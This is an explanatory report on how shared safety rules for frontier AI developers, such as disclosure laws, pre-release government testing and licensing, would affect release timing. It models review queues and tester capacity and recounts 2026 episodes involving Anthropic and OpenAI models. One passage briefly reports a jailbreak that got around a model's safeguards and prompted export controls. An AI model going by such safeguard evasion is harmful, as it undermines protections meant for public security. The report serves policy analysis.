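# How common safety standards for frontier AI developers affect the pace of model releases

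## What a common standard is and how the pace of releases is measured

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models available at the time. A few companies build such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and since 2023 governments have debated whether all of these companies should have to meet the same safety requirements. A common standard is a safety requirement that binds every developer above a stated threshold in the same way, whether it is a law, a licence or an enforceable agreement. Much of the argument over common standards is about speed. Some people expect a shared rule to delay new models and see the delay as a drawback, some want the delay, and some think one clear rule would save time that companies now lose to unclear or conflicting ones.

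Whether a common standard slows releases depends largely on what it requires and on what one counts, such as public launch or first internal use. Suppose a company finishes training a model on 1 March and plans to put it on sale on 1 May, but a rule that binds every lab requires a four-week test by a government body before public release. The launch might slip to the end of May. It might not slip at all if the company hands the model over in March and the government's testers work alongside its own. It might slip to July if other models are ahead in the queue. Meanwhile, the company's own researchers may be using the model every day.

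### The stages between training and the public

Every rule about releases must apply to some stage of a model's development or deployment. The first stage is training, when the developer fits the model to very large amounts of data and then refines its behaviour in further rounds. Internal deployment usually comes next. The company's own staff use the model, including for research on the next one, before or without any public release. A limited preview gives access to partners the developer has chosen. General availability means that any customer can use the model.

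In practice, developers sometimes release a model only to selected users. In April 2026 Anthropic released its Mythos model to a restricted group. The model could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems without human help, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of rules for frontier AI by the Washington think tank CSIS. On 9 November Anthropic put Claude Fable 5.2 on general sale but offered Claude Mythos 5.2 only to verified organisations. The two are the same underlying model, but Mythos has fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup that draws on the vendors' own pages. OpenAI likewise limited its GPT-6 Cyber model to approved security customers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. A rule that counted only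 general availability as a release would not have covered these restricted releases.

Other developers skip the preview and publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine what it does, for anyone to download. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 this way in June 2026, according to the model tables of the research institute Epoch AI. A developer cannot recall downloaded copies, so a check meant to prevent a dangerous release has to happen before the weights are published.

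### Requirements that can hold a release, and requirements that cannot

The mildest requirements are that a developer publish a safety framework, which is its policy on which capabilities call for which safeguards, and report serious incidents. Nobody has to approve the framework. A stricter requirement is an audit, in which an outsider checks whether the company follows its policy. An audit can lead to changes that slow later models, but when audits are yearly, a developer does not have to wait for one before releasing a finished model.

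Testing before release delays a finished model at least until the test is over. Under a licensing rule, the wait has no fixed end because the authority can refuse permission. A limit on the rate of development takes effect earliest, before the model is finished.

| Requirement | How it can hold up a launch | Example | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework and incident reports | Only if the documents are late | California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 |
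| Audit of the company | Indirectly, if the findings force changes | Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |
| Notice and testing before release | For as long as the test lasts | Testing agreements between the US government and five developers | Voluntary |
| Licensing with power to refuse | Until the authority grants permission | Approval of new medicines by the US Food and Drug Administration | In force for medicines; for AI models, a 2023 proposal |
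| Limit on the rate of development | By delaying the model itself | A standard against large jumps in capability between model generations | A 2023 proposal |

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, has testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. These agreements are not a common standard, because the companies chose to enter them. The executive order of June 2026 also kept the government's early access to models voluntary, as CSIS notes. No US statute requires a licence for frontier models or limits how fast they are released, so the table's licensing example comes from medicine.

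Limiting the pace of AI progress would also require a way to measure it. OpenAI has recently suggested tracking the perplexity of its base models over time, according to the commentator thezvi in *AI #197*. A base model is the product of the first and largest round of training, and perplexity measures how badly it predicts text, so a falling figure indicates progress. A regulator using this measure would still have to decide where to set the limit.

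### From licensing to disclosure

Licensing was one of the first serious proposals. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models and revoke the licences of companies that broke its safety standards. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) set out a fuller scheme later that year. Academics and employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft co-wrote it, though according to the paper, a listed author does not necessarily endorse all of it.

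"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" bases its case for regulation on three difficulties. Dangerous capabilities can appear without warning during development. Once a model is in wide use, its developer cannot reliably prevent misuse. Models also spread quickly, which lets people get around the safeguards. These difficulties favour checks before release, because mistakes are harder to undo afterwards, but the paper also calls for oversight throughout a model's life.

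Anderljung and colleagues proposed a system with three parts: a process for setting safety standards, registration and reporting so that regulators could see what developers were doing, and a way to enforce compliance. For enforcement, they considered a supervisory authority with the power to punish violations, and also licences for the deployment and "potentially the development" of frontier AI. Under their initial standards, a risk assessment with outside scrutiny would determine how a model could be deployed, ranging from no restrictions to no deployment at all. They listed the standard against large jumps in capability among the stricter measures they thought future models might need. They treated pace as a problem in both directions, since a regulator could stifle innovation or move too slowly to keep up with the technology.

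Of these parts, US states have so far enacted mainly registration and reporting. They let developers write their own safety frameworks, and New York, for example, enforces its rules with fines rather than a licence that a company could lose. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, a demanding bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. CSIS compared six state bills with the European Union's code of practice, an international set of company commitments and a proposal from Anthropic, and found that the most demanding state bills had failed while those close to existing industry practice had become law. New York's bill initially required outside evaluation of models, but legislators removed the requirement after fierce opposition. California's legislators added an outside evaluation requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed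 it before the final vote, so developers there need only disclose whether they used an outside evaluator.

Three state laws came out of this process. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, while New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). In December 2026, only California's law of the three binds developers. The EU AI Act also binds developers that offer their models in Europe, and it covers more models and more kinds of harm than any of the state laws.

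California and New York both regulate models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and both place the heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The rules are aimed at extreme harms, meaning incidents in which a model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. Computing power is only a rough measure of capability. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 took about 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train, which is below the threshold, and that xAI's Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶, which is well above it, yet Epoch rates GPT-5 as more capable. Epoch labels both estimates speculative, and New York's threshold also counts later fine-tuning, so it is not certain that GPT-5 falls below it.

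The New York duties show how little these laws require at launch. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026), but there is no waiting period. Large developers must also maintain a public safety framework, register with the state by 1 January 2027 and regularly submit summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. A rule about public releases would miss this internal use, although submitting a summary does not stop it.

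The Illinois law is the hardest to classify. The Paypers describes its extra requirement as independent audits of safety compliance, while CSIS discusses it under the heading of third-party model evaluations. The difference could matter a lot for release dates. A periodic audit of the company can happen at any time of year, but an evaluation of each new model, if required before deployment, would work much like a pre-release test.

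Disclosure laws might still slow a launch indirectly. New York requires a large developer's framework to cover its deployment decisions, so the company puts in writing the conditions under which it will release a model. The state's attorney general can sue over false statements, and a company that launched in breach of its published conditions would presumably take a legal risk it did not face when the document was voluntary. The penalties are small, though. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation, equal to 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company in the large-developer class, and $3 million for later violations.

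It is also debatable whether the state laws together amount to one standard. In her signing statement, published on EIN Presswire as *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, New York's governor Kathy Hochul said that her state's law built on California's to create "a unified benchmark". The two laws share their thresholds and most of their structure. But a developer has 72 hours to report a serious incident in New York and 15 days in California, and Illinois adds the audit requirement. A company that operates in all three states will probably meet the strictest version of each requirement.

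Federal officials have tried to override such state laws, but no statute does so yet. As of late November 2026, the main attempts were an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Lori Trahan, who wrote the leading House bill with Republican Jay Obernolte, was reworking it so that stricter state laws would survive, but Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

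### Three measures of pace

People who say that a rule "slows AI down" can mean at least three things. The rule may lengthen the release lag, which is the time from the end of a model's training to its general availability. It may lengthen the release interval, which is the time between one release and the next by the same developer. Or it may slow the rate at which the best available capability rises, regardless of who supplies it.

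These measures can diverge. If review adds four weeks to every model from the company with the May launch, but its researchers keep working on the next model during the wait, the release lag grows by four weeks. After the first delayed launch, the intervals between releases are the same as before because every date has moved by the same amount. The capability of the models on sale stays four weeks behind where it would have been but improves at the same rate. An opponent of the rule could accurately cite the longer lag, and a supporter the unchanged rate of improvement. If the review instead takes up staff time or computing power that the next model needs, the intervals also lengthen and capability improves more slowly.

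Release lag is the measure closest to the legal question and the hardest to observe, because developers seldom publish the date on which training ended. Other dates give rough limits. TecAdmin lists June 2026 as the knowledge cutoff of Claude Fable 5.2, the point at which its training data stop. Training cannot have ended before then, and the model was released on 9 November, so the lag was at most a little over five months. OpenAI's o3 gives a lower limit. Epoch AI records that it was publicly known from 20 December 2024 and available from 16 April 2025, 117 days later. The lag was longer than that if OpenAI released the same version it had announced, but it may not have done so.

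Intervals between releases are easier to measure, since release dates are public. Epoch lists dates for Claude Opus, long Anthropic's largest line of models, from Opus 4 in May 2025 to Opus 4.8 in May 2026. The successive gaps are 75, 111, 73, 70 and 42 days. That looks like acceleration, although five gaps are not many. The average gap also depends on what counts as a release. It is 74 days for Opus models alone, and 46 if one includes the smaller Sonnet and Haiku models released in the same period. A developer could also lower its average by splitting one improvement into two launches.

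The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks into a single score, is the most useful source for the third measure. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem in steps before answering) in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, five points above the previous high. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) note in *The Epoch Brief* that this score is above the trend but is a single data point.

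The lead changes often. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Epoch AI calculated that 17 models, including Claude 3 Opus, led between then and June 2026, with a median lead of about seven weeks. The longest of these leads, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days. The count includes changes between models from the same company, such as when o1 overtook o1-mini, also from OpenAI. Epoch also treats any increase in the top score as a change of lead, even one well within the margin of error. A stricter test would moderately lengthen several of the leads.

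At 14 points a year, the index rises about 1.1 points in four weeks. Epoch's published uncertainty range for a single model, GPT-5.5, ran from 156.4 to 165.9, so a four-week delay that applied to every company would be very hard to see in any one score. But four weeks is more than half the time a company typically stays at the top. A rule that delayed only the leading company by that long could erase most of its lead, while one that delayed every company equally would leave the order of release unchanged.

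## How a required review adds time to a release

A review before release usually has five steps. The developer submits the model and any documents the reviewer asks for. The submission then waits until a team of testers is free. The team tests the model and reports its findings. If the findings are bad enough, the developer has to change something, such as the filters that block dangerous requests, and show that the change works. Finally, the reviewer clears the model for release. Because the developer can often run its own tests at the same time, a review can last much longer than the delay it causes.

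The testing step involves a lot of manual work. A model's performance depends on the software tools and instructions around it, so testers have to try many set-ups to find out what the model can do at its best, according to IFP, a Washington think tank that has estimated what such work costs. They also comb through hundreds of pages of the model's written reasoning to see whether it brute-forced a solution or failed only because the question was flawed. Developers often hand over a version with its safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see the capabilities underneath, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is CAISI's parent body.)

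Agents, models that carry out long tasks without human prompting, are harder to check. In the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor gives the example of booking a flight. An agent might book the right flight but make a huge mistake on the way, which a tester would find only by examining every step. This kind of testing has no standard process yet, so it is hard to predict how long a thorough review of an agent would take.

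### A formula for the added delay

A simple formula for the average delay, in days, is:

**D = max(0, W + R − I) + pF**

W is the wait for a reviewer, R is the length of the review, and I is the length of the developer's own testing, which here starts on the day of submission. The review delays the launch only if the wait and the review together take longer than that testing, and the "max" keeps this part of the delay from falling below zero. The variable p is the chance that the reviewer requires changes the developer would not otherwise have made, and F is the time those changes take.

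Suppose the review and the developer's own tests both take 30 days and a reviewer is available immediately. The two finish together, so the first part of the formula is zero. If there is a one-in-five chance of changes that take 20 days, the average added delay is 0.2 × 20, or 4 days. The table varies the other inputs but keeps this allowance for changes. All the inputs are illustrative.

| Case | W | R | I | Average added delay |
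|---|---|---|---|---|
| A reviewer is free at once | 0 | 30 | 30 | 4 days |
| The model waits 20 days for a reviewer | 20 | 30 | 30 | 24 days |
| The review takes 90 days | 0 | 90 | 30 | 64 days |
| The developer must finish its own tests before it submits | 0 | 30 | 0 | 34 days |

The first and last cases have the same review and the same amount of testing. The release comes 30 days later in the last case only because the rule makes the developer finish testing before the review starts. A law that required a complete file of safety evidence at submission would have this effect, even if the review period it set were short.

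Delays also vary widely around these averages. In the first case, four launches out of five have no delay and the fifth slips by 20 days. A company that has booked data centre capacity and promised customers a date can't plan around an average of 4 days.

Required changes delay a release more if the changed model has to go back to the end of the queue. In the second case, the 20 days of changes would be followed by another 20 days of waiting and 30 of review, so F would be 70 rather than 20. The average delay would rise from 24 days to 34, assuming the model passes the second time.

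### How long developers test their own models

The same review can cause very different delays depending on how much time a developer already allows for safety work before release, and that time has changed a lot. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, and the company said it spent more than six months in between making the model safer. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to evaluate its newest models.

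A 30-day review with no queue would have added about 4 days to a launch like GPT-4's, all because the reviewer might require changes. If a developer tests for only a week, the same review adds 27 days. The rule therefore most delays the developers that test for the shortest time, which supporters of review may well consider fair.

A required review also changes what a developer gains by testing less. If the review takes 30 days, a company that cuts its own testing from 30 days to 10 still can't launch before day 30, though it might make the cut anyway to save money.

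Evidence on testing times in 2026 is thinner. System cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's tests, show that outside testers take part. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and none found by CAISI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. But these lists don't show how many days the testers had. Release lags set only a loose upper limit on testing time. Claude Fable 5.2's lag was at most a little over five months, so Anthropic can't have tested the finished model for longer than that. If testing took anywhere from a few days to five months, a 30-day review could delay a release by anywhere from 4 days to about 30.

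Developers would probably also change their testing in response to a rule. Suppose a company extends its own tests from 30 days to 45 to reduce the chance of required changes from 20% to 5%. The review now adds an average of 1 day instead of 4, but the launch comes after an average of 46 days instead of 34. The added time would appear in the company's schedule as ordinary testing, so a regulator that counted only the days after the company had finished its own work would report that the rule had become less of a burden.

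### When a delay lengthens the interval between releases

If a lab plans to release a model every 60 days and the review delays each release by the 24 days shown in the table, launches planned for days 60, 120 and 180 move to days 84, 144 and 204. They are still 60 days apart, so the lab still releases about 6.1 models a year.

If all work on the next model stops during the delay, however, the interval grows to 84 days and the lab releases about 4.3 models a year. By the fifth launch it is 120 days behind its original plan. If the lab loses only half that much work, for example because a third of the staff are busy with the review and the rest are short of computing power, the interval is 72 days and the lab releases about 5.1 models a year.

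It's hard to say which of these is closest to real labs. Large developers have enough people to train one model while others prepare the last one for launch. However, a reviewer will want to question the people who know most about a model's dangerous capabilities, and the lab may also need those people for the next model. A lab might also need customers to use one model before it can improve the next. Dean Ball, who contributed to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, argues in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that Anthropic could have improved Fable's guardrails quickly with data from large-scale public use, but could not get that data while the model was unavailable. If he is right, a delay before launch postpones some safety work as well as sales.

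The interval also stays at 60 days only if the delay is about the same each time. If each model waits five days longer than the last, the interval becomes 65 days, even if the lab never pauses its work. Waits can grow like this when many labs depend on one reviewer.

### The queue that a common rule creates

Under a common standard, every covered lab has to send its models to the same reviewers, or to a limited number of approved ones. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives a rough idea of what happens next. Call the average number of submissions a month λ, and the number of reviews that the reviewer could complete in a month of constant work μ. The share of the time that the reviewer is busy is ρ = λ/μ. If submissions arrive at random and some reviews take much longer than others, the average wait before a review starts is:

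**mean wait = ρ / (μ − λ)**

A reviewer who can handle 2 models a month and receives 1 is busy half the time, and the average wait is half a month. At 1.8 submissions a month, the reviewer can still keep up in principle, but the average wait is 4.5 months, so an 80% rise in submissions makes the wait nine times as long. Backlogs form because submissions sometimes come in bunches and some reviews overrun. A reviewer who is busy half the time soon clears a backlog, but one who is busy 90% of the time takes months, and more submissions arrive before it is gone.

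Using the average wait in the delay formula underestimates the delay. With 1 submission a month, the average wait is 15 days and the average review takes another 15. For a developer that tests for 30 days, the formula gives a delay of only 4 days, all of it for possible changes. But a review that finishes before testing ends doesn't bring the launch forward, so it can't offset the days added by one that finishes late. Under the queue model's assumptions, the average overrun is e^(−(μ − λ)I)/(μ − λ), with I in months, which is 11 days here. Adding the 4 days for possible changes gives an average delay of 15 days.

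| Submissions a month | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Mean wait | Mean added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.5 months | 15 days |
| 1.5 | 75% | 1.5 months | 40 days |
| 1.8 | 90% | 4.5 months | 127 days |

These figures assume one team that reviews models in order of arrival. The average wait would be half as long if every review took the same time, and it could be shorter still if labs booked their slots in advance. But rival labs may want to launch at about the same time, which would make the bunching worse and the wait longer.

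Extra capacity greatly shortens the wait when the reviewer is almost fully booked. If the reviewer in the last row could handle 4 models a month instead of 2, the average wait would fall from 4.5 months to about 6 days. The length of the queue therefore depends mostly on how many testers the government or the approved auditors can employ, and the text of the safety standard may have little effect on it.

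### How much CAISI can review

CAISI is the obvious candidate to run required reviews in the United States. The government recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. By 5 May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to NIST. The total appears to include models that were already on the market as well as unreleased ones. OpenAI and Anthropic first made testing agreements with the center in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. If the count began with those agreements, CAISI completed between 1.4 and 2.5 evaluations a month, so the 2 a month in the queue example is plausible. CAISI may have had room for more, since the count doesn't show how long its staff sat idle.

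A mandatory review might also require more thorough evaluations. CAISI's voluntary tests inform the government and the developer but don't have to end in a decision. An official who must sign a clearance, and may have to defend it after an accident, will probably want more tests.

Anthropic's release intervals give a rough estimate of demand for reviews. It has averaged 74 days between Opus models and 46 days between Claude models of any size. If all five US labs with CAISI agreements released at the same pace, they would submit about 2.1 models a month under a rule covering only their largest models, and about 3.3 a month under a rule covering all models. Both rates exceed the reviewer's capacity of 2 a month, so the backlog would keep growing and the queue formula would no longer apply. At 3.3 a month, about 16 models would be waiting after a year, which is eight months of work for the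 reviewer. The labs could launch models only as fast as the reviewer cleared them, however much work they did in parallel.

Some of these assumptions are pessimistic. The other four labs may release less often than Anthropic, and one review could cover several closely related models. But CAISI also studies foreign models, which takes testers away from the queue. According to NIST, it has assessed the Chinese model GLM-5.2.

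CAISI is small for such a task. It had about $15 million for the 2026 financial year, from a $10 million appropriation and half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund. IFP estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year in total. At that rate, $15 million would pay for about 43 people, with nothing left for computing power. Britain's AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer. The Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at one-eighth of AISI's, but that excludes the loan.

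IFP estimated that CAISI would need $26 million a year for a minimal version of the work that the AI Action Plan assigns to it, and $84 million for all of it. The president requested $27 million for 2027. On the generous assumption that the number of reviews rises in proportion to the budget, from 2 a month at $15 million, CAISI could complete about 3.5 reviews a month at $26 million. The average wait would then be about 13 days with 2.1 submissions a month, but nearly six months with 3.3, the rate if minor models were also covered. At $84 million, the wait would be about a day whether or not minor models were covered.

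In practice, capacity would not rise in proportion to funding. Only $13.7 million of IFP's larger budget is for running evaluations and monitoring the field, while $24.6 million is for developing tests and standards. IFP expects a set of tests, once built, to last for many years before it needs major updates, which would free staff to run them. But Ball wrote in June 2026 that a safety standard published the next day might be irrelevant by September. If tests become outdated nearly that fast, much of the staff will always be building new ones.

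Hiring is another obstacle. Most federal salaries stop at $195,200, while the median software engineer at leading AI companies earns more than $500,000, according to Salvador, Crovitz and Mahmood's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*. Experts from industry may also have to sell most of their shares in technology companies to join. Michael Kratsios, the president's top science and technology official, told Congress that testing experts were especially hard to recruit, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. CAISI's chemistry and biology team and its cyber team are not hiring, according to the center's careers page on NIST's website.

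Congress has considered larger sums. A House committee approved a bill with $20 million a year for CAISI, and its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, said the center would eventually need closer to $100 million. A House draft described by Cybersecurity Dive would provide $300 million over three years and let CAISI pay critical technical experts more than the usual federal limits. The higher pay may matter as much as the larger budget, because more funding doesn't shorten the wait for reviews if CAISI can't fill its posts.

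The center has been losing people. It has had no permanent director since the last one resigned after a few months in the job, and the Associated Press reports other departures. In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The move could give the center more influence and perhaps more funding, but it would not add testers.

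### The arguments over pre-approval

Opponents of pre-approval often cite the speed of the industry. In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, an article for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, Castro points out that AI companies develop models in months, while the Federal Aviation Administration takes five to nine years to review the safety of new aircraft. A five-year review would be far too long for a frontier model, since Anthropic, at its recent pace, would release about 25 new Opus models in that time.

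But government review does not have to take five years. CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations in too short a time to have spent years on each. The aircraft comparison is better evidence of what can happen once a clearance has legal force and officials are held responsible for mistakes. In the formula, R could gradually rise from 30 days towards 90, and the delay from 4 days towards 64, without any change in the law. David Sacks and other White House AI advisers have warned that overzealous testing could slow deployment no matter who runs it, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

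Castro also worries that officials would delay or reshape models for political reasons. The formula can't capture this well, because it treats p as a stable chance of failing a known test. If p depends on a company's standing with the White House, an average across all companies is of little use to a company that is out of favour. Castro would prefer that Congress give CAISI more money for voluntary testing. The same money would shorten the queue if testing became mandatory.

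Ball objects that delays reduce revenue. Frontier models cost an enormous amount to train, and he argues that developers earn back a significant fraction of that cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink. Every week of delay shortens that period. Ball has an interest here, since he disclosed in the same essay that OpenAI was his future employer, but that doesn't determine whether his argument is sound.

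If the profitable period would have lasted 120 days from the planned launch and rivals launch on schedule, a 4-day delay shortens it by 3%, a 24-day delay by 20% and a 64-day delay by 53%. If training was expensive enough, losing 20% could determine whether the model makes money. But if the rule also imposes a 24-day delay on the rival model that would have ended the profitable period, the period starts and ends 24 days later and lasts just as long. The company still has to finance its costs for 24 more days and can still lose sales to a developer the rule doesn't cover, but it keeps most of the revenue that Ball is concerned about.

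Uneven waits for review may do more commercial harm than long ones. Even when a common rule sets the same requirements for every lab, one lab may wait two months in a busy queue and the next hardly at all, because of when each submitted its model.

Ball's main criticism, made in June 2026, was that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get permission for a broad release. He expected the government to keep answering "no" until it had a standard. In the formula, p is then close to 1 and F has no upper limit, so no one can estimate the delay. This is also the best argument that a clear common rule could speed up releases. If a vague rule gives a developer a 50% chance of 40 days of changes, the average delay is 20 days. A published test that reduces this to a 20% chance of 20 days cuts the average delay to 4 days. But the clear rule saves time only relative to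 a vague approval process, and it still adds time compared with having no approval process.

Ball favors having licensed private bodies audit each company, including its internal use of AI, with less emphasis on checking individual models. Releases would not have to wait for these audits. Supporters of mandatory review see this as the weakness of such schemes, because a company that did well in its audit could still release a dangerous model.

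In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) argues for mandatory review of each frontier model. He compares AI models with cars, medicines and nuclear energy, which the government regulates before they reach the public. A voluntary system fails, he argues, because companies can leave it. He also thinks that without a formal review the government will review models informally, as it did in June 2026 when it blocked a model without a systematic evaluation. He thinks a statutory process would at least be more predictable. Sexton accepts that speed is a problem, since agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration can take years to act. He considers CAISI's budget too small for the job and wants at least $100 million a year.

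Several features of Sexton's proposal would reduce the delay or its effects. Evaluation would run throughout development, so reviewers could start on early versions of a model. If they began 60 days before the developer's final round of tests, even a 90-day review would add only the 4 days for possible changes. This is the best case, because the finished model may behave differently from the early versions and need some of the tests again. Sexton would also set deadlines for decisions to block or release a model. These would prevent endless waits, but the law would have to specify whether developers could release a model that reviewers had not reached in time. Finally, he would let trusted defenders of critical infrastructure use a model before everyone else, so some of the people who most need it would not have to wait for the general release, which would still be delayed just as long.

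Sexton says that the aim is not to slow AI development. Other supporters of mandatory audits would welcome some delay. They think that a company should not release a model until it can show that the model is safe, and that no company can risk holding back unless a rule binds its rivals too. The delay might also lead developers to spend more on safety research.

That argument justifies only some of the delay in the formula. Required changes can make a model safer, and the review can uncover problems that the developer missed, but a model gets no safer while it waits for an available tester. In the 24-day example, 20 of the days are queueing, so even someone who wants slower and more careful releases has good reason to pay for more testers.

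## What happened when the US government reviewed models in 2026

In the summer of 2026, the US government intervened in the release of models from two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. The dates are public, so one can count the days each company lost. But no common standard was in force at the time. Officials dealt with each company separately, and no law required OpenAI to wait.

### From testing agreements to an executive order

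In May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined OpenAI and Anthropic in giving CAISI early access to their models, so the center could test new models from all the leading US labs. Launches did not depend on the results.

Anthropic's April announcement of Mythos and its hacking abilities prompted the White House to prepare an executive order. President Trump planned to sign it on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders, according to *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that Trump said he did not want the federal government to slow innovation. The May draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model, while some industry officials wanted 14. The order Trump signed on 2 June set the period at 30 days,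 according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

In *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), Trump gave the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) 60 days to use a classified benchmark to set the level of hacking ability at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA, the Treasury and the government's cybersecurity agency had the same deadline to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to such models and help choose trusted partners to receive them early.

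The order's period of up to 30 days ends when the developer gives the model to "other trusted partners", who have it before the public does. News reports often describe the period as a review before release, which can obscure the partners-only stage that follows. The order sets no limit on that stage, so a developer could spend the full 30 days with the government and still be weeks away from general availability.

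One clause bars reading this part of the order as authorizing a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called the scheme "voluntary in form" but noted that it was the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before deployment. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), from the law firm Skadden, advised developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days. A company that took this advice might launch later even if no official asked it to wait.

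### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off every foreign national's access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. This applied to people "whether inside or outside the United States", including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The department acted under export controls, which can treat giving a foreigner access to a technology as an export even when it happens inside the country. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationalities in real time, according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic disabled both models for everyone late on Friday 12 June, according to Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026).

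According to the risk consultancy RANE (2026), the trigger was a jailbreak that got around Mythos 5's safeguards in a way that threatened national security. Amazon had given the administration a report on the jailbreak, and White House officials then worried that China could get access to the model.

Access returned in stages, starting in late June, when the authorities let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5 again, according to DW. On 30 June Anthropic announced that the department had lifted the controls, in a notice reproduced by the software developer Willison (2026). Fable returned worldwide the next day. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Bove (2026). DW reports that Lutnick listed Anthropic's commitments in a letter seen by Reuters,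 including proactively looking for security risks and addressing them. Anthropic had also added guardrails against the weakness Amazon's researchers had found.

The controls made Fable unavailable to customers for 19 days but did not delay its release, because it was already on sale. The episode is better evidence of how long officials and a company take to settle a safety dispute than of how long a pre-release review takes.

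The department used export law because it was concerned about foreign access, but American customers lost Fable too because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners. A company with a reliable identity check might have kept serving Americans throughout, so the lack of one was partly responsible for the 19 days US customers went without the model.

### The staggered launch of GPT-5.6

On 24 June, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the government wanted the company to release its next model first to a short list of trusted partners and would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview. The request came out of talks with the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy, according to Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*. Officials worried about how people might misuse such a capable model.

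OpenAI launched the model, GPT-5.6, two days later. Its most powerful version, Sol, went to about 20 partners that the US government had approved, according to *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview* (Constantin, 2026). But OpenAI wrote in its own announcement that it had shared the partners' participation with the government, which could mean that it merely informed officials. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch, and OpenAI made the model generally available on 9 July.

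Researchers estimating regulatory delay usually have to guess when a product would have launched without the regulator, but in this case Altman gave a date. He wrote on 26 June that OpenAI had planned an open launch for that day and called the change "bad news", according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. If his account is accurate, the request delayed general availability by 13 days. The delay could be longer, because OpenAI had already shown officials its plans and the model's capabilities and may have moved the date before then.

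The launch came one day after the reported approval, which suggests that the model was ready and OpenAI was waiting for permission. All 13 days fell in the partners-only stage, for which Trump's order sets no time limit. Officials made their request more than a month before the 1 August deadline for the benchmark and the framework, so OpenAI could not have looked up what it had to do to pass.

### The confidential framework and Astra

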